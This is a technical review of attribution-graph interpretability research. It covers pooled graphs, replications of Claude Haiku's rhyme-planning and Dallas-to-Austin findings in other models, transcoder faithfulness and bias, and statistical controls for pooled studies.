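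Another approach is to look for motifs, which are small patterns of connections that occur unusually often. Biologists developed this method to study networks of genes. In a feedforward loop, for example, A influences C both directly and through B. The Dallas graph has such loops. An informal analysis counted every three-node pattern in 99 graphs from Neuronpedia, covering tasks such as arithmetic, code and factual recall. It then compared the counts with those in 1,000 randomly rewired versions of each graph. Feedforward loops were more common than expected in all 99 graphs, by an average of 25.7 standard deviations.

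This regularity may come more from the method than from the models. An attribution graph includes direct effects between features in distant layers, so if A feeds B and B feeds C, there will often be an edge from A to C as well. The comparison with randomly rewired graphs is also questionable. The rewired graphs were supposed to contain only edges from earlier to later layers, which would rule out pairs of nodes connected in both directions. Yet the analysis found that such pairs were much more common in the rewired graphs than in the real ones. The rewired graphs therefore seem to have had some backward edges, which would leave them with fewer feedforward loops and exaggerate the difference.

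The motif counts give little information about individual tasks. The average profiles of different tasks had similarities of 0.90 to 0.998, where 1 means identical. Profiles of a single graph at different pruning thresholds had similarities of 0.84 to 0.99, so the choice of threshold could affect a profile as much as the task does.

### Shortlists for people to study

Some projects pool graphs only to decide which ones a person should look at. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used an early version of this idea in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, before the 2025 attribution graphs, to find behaviours that nobody had thought to look for. They clustered many passages of ordinary text by the activity they produced in Pythia-70M, by the model's gradients (how sensitive its output was to changes in that activity), or by both. They then computed one feature circuit for each cluster, thousands in total,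 so the prompts were pooled before any circuit existed.

Some clusters involved more than one mechanism. In one, the model had to continue sequences such as 3 followed by 4. The circuit for this cluster included general features for the next item in a sequence, and narrow features that detect a repeated pattern and copy the earlier number. In another, the model predicted "to" for two different grammatical reasons. Marks and colleagues had no overall measure of how many clusters and circuits were correct, and they call evaluating them an open problem. The collection is best understood as a long list of candidates, a few of which people have interpreted.

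Patel and colleagues ran a similar search over attribution graphs. They collected 1,000 Wikipedia passages of one or two sentences, leaving out those where the next word was too predictable or was only a function word. Their pipeline annotated a graph for each passage, and GPT-5.4 used several criteria to rate how interesting each graph was. The researchers reviewed the top 10 by hand and judged 2 to be interesting.

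One of these came from the sentence "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma completes with "Fork". The graph contained many features about rivers, although the passage never mentions water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that it had planned ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for part of a river, so the features may only have helped to predict "Fork". The other graph, from a sentence about a film winning the Academy Award for Best something, had separate supernodes for several award categories, which suggests that the model was considering them in parallel.

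Both are hypotheses that would need interventions to test. The search also had no comparison group. If a person had reviewed 10 random graphs and found 2 interesting ones, the ratings would have been no help. There may also have been more than 2 interesting graphs among the 1,000, since nobody examined the other 990.

Researchers can also combine two graphs by subtracting one from the other. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) trace the same prompt before and after editing a fact in the model, for instance so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They use the same dictionary for both graphs. Features that disappear after the edit may have contributed to the old answer, and features that appear may contribute to the new one.

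Most of the changes have little to do with the edited fact. Across 500 edits to Gemma 2 2B, 94 per cent of the features in the graph after the edit counted as new. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much features changed on prompts about other subjects, which the edit should not have affected. Only 14 per cent of the features rose by more than this background level, and 3 per cent fell by more.

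For 24 edits, they tested the selected features by changing them in the original model. Activating the top 5 per cent of the new features raised the logit of the new answer by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by ordinary influence. The two methods were about equally good at suppressing the old answer (42.4 and 41.3). With the background filter, subtraction did worse on this second test (24.8 against 35.3). Comparing graphs therefore helped to find features for the new fact, but was no better than using a single graph for the old one.

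The edit also makes the dictionary less reliable, because researchers trained it on the original model. On edited prompts, the share of the output that the graph could trace through features rather than error nodes fell by about 0.3. Some apparent changes in the mechanism may therefore be changes in how well the dictionary describes it. Friedman and Song have also released a tool that pools scores over several phrasings of the same fact, but they haven't yet evaluated it. For now, their method produces a shortlist of features for people to examine.

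### What the public collections record

The best-known public collection of attribution graphs is on Neuronpedia, where users have made thousands. Each graph records features, a description of each feature, and the strengths of the connections between them. Users can adjust how the software generates and prunes a graph, according to the site's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*. When Anthropic released its tools, it also added graphs it had not yet analysed so that others could study them.

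Other collections contain different information:

| Source | What is available | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Feature Circuits* | Thousands of clusters and their circuits | The passages in each cluster, and circuits without feature labels |
| Patel and colleagues | Code and data from their annotation pipeline | Automatic feature descriptions and supernodes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reasoning steps, transcoders and code | Whether each step was correct |

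Zhao and colleagues could train a classifier because their graphs were labeled for correctness. Graphs made by Neuronpedia users have no such label unless a researcher adds one later, so the motif analysis had to rely on broad task categories.

Neuronpedia's users also choose their own prompts. Many probably try well-known examples such as Dallas, or look for behaviour they already find interesting. A feature may therefore appear in many of their graphs without being important to the model. The Wikipedia passages that Patel and colleagues used are a more systematic sample, although their filters removed the predictable words that make up much of ordinary text.

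## Which findings from single graphs have been repeated elsewhere?

Researchers have followed up two findings from the 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in enough other models to show how well a result from one graph generalizes. The first is that Haiku picks a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. The second is that Haiku answers the Dallas prompt in two steps, recalling the state from the city and then the capital from the state.

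### How Haiku rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced "rabbit" back through the attribution graph, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the newline token, before the second line began. They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Features for the sound of "it" activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features, and the "rabbit" features then promoted the word "rabbit" at the end of the line.

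They then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, trying one token position at a time. This intervention affected the last word only at the newline. A second graph, traced from the word "like", showed the "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons, and suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording to suit "habit". In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

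The evidence therefore went well beyond one graph, but Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they couldn't tell whether the dictionary lacked the right features or the model hadn't planned. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also object that the findings rest on a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't check them.

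### What counts as a plan?

An early "rabbit" feature doesn't by itself establish a plan, so researchers looking for planning in other models first had to define it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for a feature to count as planning. Its decoder vector must promote a word that the model writes later. Suppressing the feature at an earlier position must also change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later word. If a feature has an effect only immediately before the word appears, they call it improvisation.

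Hanna and Ameisen set their own two conditions for planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to that word or concept. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, because "is" would be the natural next word whatever the capital was.

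When Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no features that met both of their requirements. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, where the model seemed to combine cues about sound with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab".

The same model did plan on some programming tasks. Of 60 it solved, Nainani and colleagues classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the rest. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. Suppressing an early feature for "1" made the model close the bracket too soon, instead of writing the comma that introduces the sorting rule. Planning in this model therefore depends on the task, and sometimes on which token it is predicting.

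### Planning in larger models

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" on more than 80 per cent of the prompts that needed it. Of the two in between, the larger did better.

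The graphs contained features for "accountant" that fed into features promoting "an". Setting these planning features to zero made "an" less likely on prompts the models had got right. Multiplying the planning features' activations by five made "an" much more likely on prompts the models had got wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These two models had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded, so they seem to have the mechanism but use it unreliably.

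Rhyming requires planning over a longer distance, and the results for it were weaker. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and traced up to 100 successful rhymes in each model. In the larger models, features that signal the approaching end of the second line cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyme. When they replaced the rhyme features there, the two largest models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time. Even without this replacement, the largest model rhymed only about 60 per cent of the time.

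That is forward planning, but they found little backward planning. They removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written after the change, then had the model finish each line while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the new wording did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old wording did. In a few graphs, the largest model did seem to prepare for short phrases such as "in the night".

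Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion, describing this kind of planning as universal across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model from one rhyme to another without using features. They averaged the model's internal state at the end of many lines with each rhyme, took the difference between the two averages, and added 1.5 times that difference at a single token of a new poem. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

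To test whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, the model had to complete the second line from all but its last word, without seeing the first line. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to their own rhymes. In one example, Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

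Both studies include Qwen 3 models, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the disagreement about backward planning. The tests also measure different things. Maar and colleagues measured whether the words alone suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen measured whether new words help more than old ones when the model is already being pushed towards the rhyme, and a strong push could hide a small benefit. The averaged difference may also capture subject matter as well as rhyme, because lines that end in "night" or "light" probably share subjects. Steering towards those lines could therefore change the middle of a line without any plan for its ending.

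### Where the rhyme is stored

Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme in every model by changing the model's state at the last word of the first line, but this is weak evidence of a plan. That word determines which rhymes are possible, so changing the state there may have much the same effect as changing the word in the prompt. An effect at the newline would be stronger evidence because a newline has no sound of its own. If changing the state there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information to the newline and used it later.

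*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested this in 14 models by replacing each model's state at the newline, in every layer, with its state from a poem with a different rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) did the same in Gemma 2 2B. These results and the steering experiments show that few models use the newline as Haiku does.

| Model | Effect of changing the newline | Tested by |
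|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Changes the last word | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | New rhyme in 67% of lines | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | New rhyme, slightly less often than when steering at the last word | Maar and colleagues |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | New rhyme in 0.9% of lines (0.3% with no change) | Jacopin |
| Gemma 3, 1 to 12 billion | New rhyme in at most 1% | Ma and Rui |
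| Qwen 3, 0.6 to 32 billion | New rhyme in at most 7% | Ma and Rui |
| Llama 3, 1 to 70 billion | New rhyme in at most 2% | Ma and Rui |

Model size alone can't explain this pattern, since Llama 3 70B doesn't use the newline and Gemma 2 9B does. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models they tested is too large to be explained by the small sample.

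The information can also be present without having any effect. With a simple linear test, Ma and Rui could predict the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest model of each family, including the Qwen and Llama models that don't use it there. In Gemma 3 27B, they found five attention heads that move the information from the last word to the newline and account for about 90 per cent of the effect. An ordinary attribution graph wouldn't have identified these heads.

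Jacopin also repeated the "green" experiment more directly, using public cross-layer transcoders for models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the intervention worked at only one position, as in Haiku. In Haiku that position was the newline, but in these models it was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. Random features also tended to have their largest effects there. The single effective position is therefore not evidence that these models use the same mechanism as Haiku.

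Jacopin then intervened at the newline and let the models write the whole line. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word 703 times, as in "Around the town, she went about", which keeps the original rhyme. The number of lines ending with the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but many of these lines had used "around" earlier and then repeated it or rhymed with it. With such lines excluded, the number fell from 20 to 4.

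Jacopin chose features by the words they promote instead of tracing a graph, so he may have missed the ones that represent a plan. But replacing the whole newline state doesn't depend on finding the right features, and it had almost no effect on the rhyme either. The original experiment is also hard to repeat exactly, because Lindsey and colleagues didn't report how strongly they changed the features, and the best strength in Jacopin's tests varied from 1 to 25.

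Researchers have found in many models that the state at the end of the first line influences a rhyme several words later. The evidence that a model stores particular candidate words at the newline and writes towards them still comes mainly from Haiku. Even in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, researchers changed a family of rhymes, not a plan for one word such as "rabbit".

### From Dallas to Austin in other models

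Researchers have had less difficulty repeating the Dallas finding. In Haiku, suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing "say a capital" made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route through Texas is only part of their explanation.

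Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuit for this kind of question in Gemma 2 2B looks similar to the one in Claude Haiku, a far larger model. Patel and colleagues also nearly always found the intermediate step in Gemma, and the neuron circuit in Llama 3.1 8B has the same sequence of roles. The answer and the main steps are the same in all three models, but Haiku's graph consists of cross-layer features, Gemma's of features from other dictionaries, and Llama's of neurons.

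Parts with similar names can also do different things. In the Llama circuit that Arora and colleagues describe, the "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. The "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un". The group named after the city may therefore already do part of the step from city to state. The boundary between the two steps is even harder to locate in *ADAG*, which merges the two groups.

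*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces attention heads for the same prompt in Gemma 2 2B, which gives another description. It reports two signals that start from the word "Dallas". An automatic labeller described one as major cities beginning with D and the other as Dallas, Texas, and things associated with it. Another signal concerns phrases of the form "X containing Y". These signals describe how information moves between words, so they can add to the feature graph without contradicting it.

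The evidence for a general two-step mechanism comes mostly from interventions on many prompts. Lindsey and colleagues swapped in California and also places that are not US states, which needed a stronger intervention. Birardi and Paulo's much larger set of state swaps supports a reusable step from state to capital, but it doesn't show how much a model normally relies on that step rather than the shortcut, which could differ between models that pass the same swapping test.

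### The replications gathered on Neuronpedia

In August 2025, *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025) announced a joint report by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. By then, circuit-tracer was no longer the only public implementation of the method, because EleutherAI had released a library called Attribute. Goodfire had also built its own version for internal use.

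In that report, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen write that these efforts reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense but had gaps and parts that nobody could interpret. The behaviours were often less interesting than Haiku's because the models were much smaller.

The 15 circuit-tracer graphs that Patel and colleagues used as a human reference illustrate what such replications cover. Their prompts include simple sums, analogies about countries and currencies, and a question about Michael Jordan's sport in English, French and Spanish. Because there is only one graph for each prompt, they are better evidence that the method works on Gemma than that any particular mechanism is general.

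Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* examines how GPT-2 completes a range of years, a task researchers had already partly explained by hand. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 with an average of 79 active features per token. The transcoder's token accuracy was 59 per cent, in line with what Ameisen and colleagues had reported. A known task is a good test of a new method because researchers can compare the graph with an explanation they reached in another way. A match gives them more confidence in the method, even if they learn little new about GPT-2.

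For addition, such a comparison exposed a weakness in attribution graphs. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry-like operations. Attribution graphs show many "lookup table" features, each for a particular combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These features may correctly describe individual sums, but they break up the geometric pattern that connects the sums. Researchers tend to find such patterns by studying many related prompts together.

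### From one graph to many prompts

In the same report, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. The study of "a" and "an" by Hanna and Ameisen shows how this can work:

1. They inspected some of the graphs by hand and noticed features for the planned word, such as "accountant".
2. They wrote a rule to find such features in every example. A feature had to be active on the last token of the prompt, and either promote the planned word (or its beginning) or have that word in at least five of its ten top passages.
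3. They measured how much of each graph's influence passed through these features. On prompts that needed "an", the share tended to be higher when the model answered correctly.
4. They suppressed or amplified the features and compared the results with changes to random features. Amplifying random features did not improve performance.
5. They tested another explanation, that "accountant" features promote "an" directly, by holding all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, so much of the influence must pass through other features.

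The rule in the second step makes the finding easy to test on new prompts. It specifies which features in another graph would confirm or contradict the finding, which a drawing of one graph doesn't do. Applying the rule still requires a dictionary, such as a transcoder, for each model, and Hanna and Ameisen had transcoders only for Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Maar et al. and Ma and Rui avoided that limit by steering or replacing the model's state directly, so they could compare several model families and sizes up to 70 billion parameters. Neither team needed attribution graphs, but both built on the Haiku study, which had identified a specific place to look.

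## Which errors shrink as graphs are pooled, and which remain?

Repeating a finding with different tools tests it better than making more graphs with the same tools. Averaging over many graphs tends to cancel out errors that vary from graph to graph, but it does not reduce bias, which is error that pushes every graph in the same direction.

Suppose researchers want to know how much of a model's answer to questions like the Dallas one depends on an intermediate step such as "Texas". They train $m$ dictionaries and compute $n$ graphs with each. If the random errors are independent, the typical error of the overall average is

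$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mn}},$$

where $\sigma$ is how much the estimates vary between prompts, $\tau$ is how much they vary between dictionaries, and $b$ is the bias. Take values of 20, 5 and 10 percentage points:

| Dictionaries | Graphs in total | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22.9 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 10.1 |

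A researcher who calculated the margin of error only from the spread between 1,000 graphs from one dictionary would report about 1.2 points. The bias and the choice of dictionary don't add to that spread, so an estimate from a large pool can look precise even when it is off by ten points.

The known errors of attribution graphs can be sorted in the same way:

| Source of error | Effect of adding graphs | What else would reduce it |
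|---|---|---|
| Peculiarities of single prompts | Shrinks, if the prompts vary | |
| The dictionary's random seed | Stays, if all graphs use one dictionary | More dictionaries |
| The pruning threshold | Stays, if all graphs use one threshold | Several thresholds |
| Computation hidden in error nodes | Stays | Better dictionaries |
| Frozen attention and missing inactive features | Stays | Graphs that include them |
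| Steps that the transcoder skips or invents | Stays | Interventions, other types of transcoder |
| Keeping only readable graphs | Stays | A record of the failures |

Random mistakes can also cause bias. For example, independent labelling errors lower the measured overlap between graphs on average, so comparing more pairs of graphs makes the estimate more precise but leaves it too low.

### What the faithfulness figures measure

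Without error terms, the replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues matched the original model's next token on half of the test prompts. That figure therefore measures how often the features alone can reproduce the original's prediction, not how accurate the graphs are.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of ending at error nodes. For a representative prompt, it was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones. The completeness scores, which count each node's inputs separately, were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Path length probably explains much of the gap in replacement scores. If each step keeps 80 per cent of the influence, a path of 2.3 steps (the cross-layer average given earlier) keeps $0.8^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. With 78 per cent and the per-layer average of 3.7 steps, the result is about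 0.40. Shorter paths can therefore raise a transcoder's replacement score, but this is an improvement only if the model's own computation is equally short.

Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much later features changed. The Spearman correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both rank the pairs of features in the same order. This supports using influence to decide which features to examine first. The correlation is of little use for detecting bias, because it would be the same if the graphs overstated every effect by half and because it covers only features that appear in the graphs.

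In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct the MLPs more accurately, did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. They also froze attention in both models, so the test could not detect any error from doing so.

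Newer scores are mostly higher, but they come from different models and prompts:

| Study | Model | Replacement score | Completeness score | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | 0.61 | 0.80 | 11.5% |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | 20–30% |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | Qwen 3 8B | 0.617 | 0.902 | 27% |

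Draye and colleagues have the best graph scores even though their transcoders leave more unexplained than those of Ameisen and colleagues, so the table doesn't show steady progress. The choice of prompts matters even more for the share of matching tokens. Mao and colleagues report that the replacement model for the smallest Qwen 3 model matched the original on 98.7 per cent of tokens. Their prompts followed fixed templates for memory tasks, which probably made many tokens easy to predict, whereas Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts on which the model was at least 80 per cent confident.

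Improving one score can also worsen another. In the 2025 report by five organisations, Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues trained GPT-2's transcoders further to match the original model's output. The gap between the two models' output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Are cross-layer transcoders rewarded for the wrong circuit?

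None of these scores would necessarily reveal a transcoder that gets the right result by the wrong route. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that training encourages this. They built a tiny network by hand, so that they knew its true circuit. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and must detect when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. It does so in two layers:

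$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first layer finds the pairs that differ, and neuron $i$ in the second layer is active only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but had no active features in the second layer. Four of its first-layer features each responded to one of the four input combinations for which the answer is "true", and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph made with this transcoder would show a lookup table, although the network computes the answer in two steps. The per-layer transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly, and their second-layer features read the intermediate values $e$ to $h$, as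 the real neuron does.

The training penalty explains why the transcoder learns the shortcut. In the formula that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty on a feature depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features would have a total length of 4. In dictionaries that use TopK, writing to extra layers adds no penalty, because only the number of active features counts. Once an early feature is active, the transcoder is therefore penalized less for using it to write the results of later steps than for representing those steps.

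Lange and colleagues looked for signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. They also traced how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence with "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph contained features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing these features changed "sell" to "selling". They found no counterpart in the cross-layer graph, which made it look as if the model had memorised the licence.

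When the work first appeared, one reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on unusual inputs, which the toy case had not tested. An author replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still differ. Another reader thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. A third had already tried a proposed remedy on Qwen 3 models, penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately, and saw little change in how features were spread across layers. Lange and colleagues accept that they don't know Gemma's true circuit, so the per-layer graph could be the wrong one.

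Evidence from larger models is mixed. For Qwen 3 8B, *Cross-Layer TopK* reports an average of 13.8 active features in the third layer, which is easy to reconstruct, and only 0.9 in the last. That fits the argument for a bias toward early features, but the number peaked in the middle of the model, at layer 16. The five-organisation report, by contrast, found that the number of active features generally rises through the model and then drops sharply in the last few layers. Haiku's cross-layer graph contained the "Texas" step, which interventions confirmed. Cross-layer transcoders therefore don't skip every intermediate step, but nobody knows how many they skip. If a transcoder skips the same kind of step on every prompt, pooling its graphs will make the model seem to rely on memory more than it does.

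Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each input. When one input made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature for that input alone, although the layer treats it like any other. This feature made the transcoder's activations sparser by replacing three others. More data of the same kind would not help, because the input would still be repeated often enough to make the false feature worthwhile.

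Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly, as well as the layer's output. In the toy case, this removed the false feature. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder features resembling single neurons accounted for most of the agreement with the MLP's Jacobian, while the other features matched it poorly. Some of that mismatch may be harmless. Olah expects superposition to blur the Jacobian, because a neuron that takes part in one feature also responds slightly to others, so even a good transcoder shouldn't match it exactly.

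### What every graph leaves out

Error nodes account for more of a model's computation in some layers than in others. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports that, with an equal number of features in every layer of Qwen 3 8B, 5 to 12 per cent of the variance was unexplained in the first few layers, but over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19. Moving more features to those layers recovered only 1.3 to 1.6 points. Counting steps over thousands of graphs will therefore tend to miss more of what happens in the middle of the model, where features are usually more abstract.

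Unusual text causes a similar imbalance. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace the source of the refusal features. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because such text is far from its usual input. If graphs of attempts to trick a model were pooled, most would have this gap, and it would be largest for the strangest tricks. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that error nodes often block the important circuits in open models too.

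Ordinary attribution graphs freeze attention, which removes the same step each time. A thousand such graphs of multiple-choice questions would all lack the step that finds the right option, and averaging them would make an incomplete account look firmly established. The graphs also leave out inactive features, so they miss mechanisms that work by suppression.

In every graph, researchers can measure the share of influence that comes from error nodes, even without explaining what those nodes represent. They have no equivalent figure for attention, because a standard graph can have a perfect completeness score without explaining why any head attended where it did.

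### What happens if people keep only the good graphs

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe their published cases as a biased sample. They tried to choose the cases before running the interventions, which guards against picking only mechanisms that passed the tests but doesn't make the cases representative of what Haiku does.

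Suppose a model uses mechanism A on half of all prompts and mechanism B on the other half. Researchers can read the graph for 40 per cent of the A prompts but only 10 per cent of the B prompts, perhaps because B depends on attention. They can then read 25 per cent of all graphs, and 80 per cent of those show A. Pooling ten times as many graphs would make the estimate of A's share more precise, but it would stay near 80 per cent when the true figure is 50.

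Researchers could correct for the different success rates if they recorded the failures and could tell from the prompts which mechanism to expect. Usually they can't tell, because the mechanism is what they want to discover. If B were never readable, reweighting the published graphs could not recover it. Discarding graphs with too many error nodes has the same effect, even if software does it by a fixed rule.

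### The statistical critique

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability needs the kind of statistical reform that other sciences have gone through. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, a pooled study that checks 10,000 features at the usual 5 per cent level would find about 500 that pass by chance.

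Méloux and colleagues reproduced the effect in BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some of its internal activity on 300 film reviews correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on that activity predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations. The classifier's success is harder to deal with because it is real, even though the model has learned nothing. The classifier can succeed because a random network still passes on information about which words it received.

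Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each result with the same analysis of a randomised network. This control matters for attribution graphs because the software will produce a graph for any network, and the edges will add up exactly even if the weights are random. Méloux and colleagues did not test attribution graphs, but they cite work that found apparently interpretable features in random transformers. A full control would take a lot of compute because it requires training a transcoder on the random network. Randomising part of a model and keeping the old transcoder takes less, but the graph might then get worse only because the transcoder no longer fits.

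Their broader proposal is to treat every explanation as an estimate. Researchers first state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure mistakes. The expected error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D\big(q(\text{model}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right].$$

Here $q$ is a question such as "what would the model answer if we suppressed the Texas features?", $q(\text{model})$ is the true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. The average is over all questions of interest. If even the best available explanation has a large error, the researchers are considering the wrong kind of explanation, and more data won't reduce that error.

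The problem is harder when several incompatible explanations have the same small error, which statisticians call non-identifiability. The merged graph of cities, states and capitals could be explained by either a general mechanism or memorised routes, and another thousand graphs of the same kind would not show which is right. Only a test for which the two explanations predict different results, such as swapping states, can separate them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* similarly notes that a circuit can match the model's output on a single prompt while computing a very different function. A local replacement model matches its own prompt by construction, so collecting more of these matches adds no evidence.

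Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the fixes for these problems so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical controls that researchers have introduced case by case. This is their reply to the objection that better methods will be enough without a general statistical framework. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. The exemption covers much of the work done with single graphs, but not claims that a model uses a given mechanism on a certain share of prompts.

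### What a pooled study should report

A study that makes such a claim could answer most of these criticisms by reporting:

- how it chose the prompts, how many graphs it attempted, and how many it discarded and why
- the replacement and completeness scores of all the graphs, including the discarded ones, and the unexplained variance in each layer
- whether the result holds with a second dictionary and with another type of transcoder
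- a margin of error that reflects differences between dictionaries and groups of similar prompts, as well as between graphs
- the same analysis of a control, such as shuffled labels or random features matched by layer, as in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025)
- interventions on a random sample of graphs, with attention free to change, including some where the graph predicts no effect
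- which other explanations would fit the results equally well

Some of these controls take little compute. Twenty random versions of a control are enough to reach the 5 per cent level, because the smallest possible p-value with $B$ versions is $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.048 when $B = 20$.

The study should also show how much its answer depends on the unreadable graphs. Suppose a step appears in 300 of 1,000 graphs and is absent from 500, while the other 200 have too many error nodes to tell. Ignoring those 200 gives a share of 37.5 per cent. But the step could occur in none or all of them, so the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent, even if every readable graph is correct. Pooling 100,000 graphs in the same proportions would not narrow that range.

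## What is lost when per-prompt graphs replace general claims?

Even a complete and correct attribution graph would be narrower in scope than a general claim about a mechanism. In their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with addition. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it can't directly show how the model computes x + y for any x and y. Similarly, it can show how the model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin", but not how it stores facts in general.

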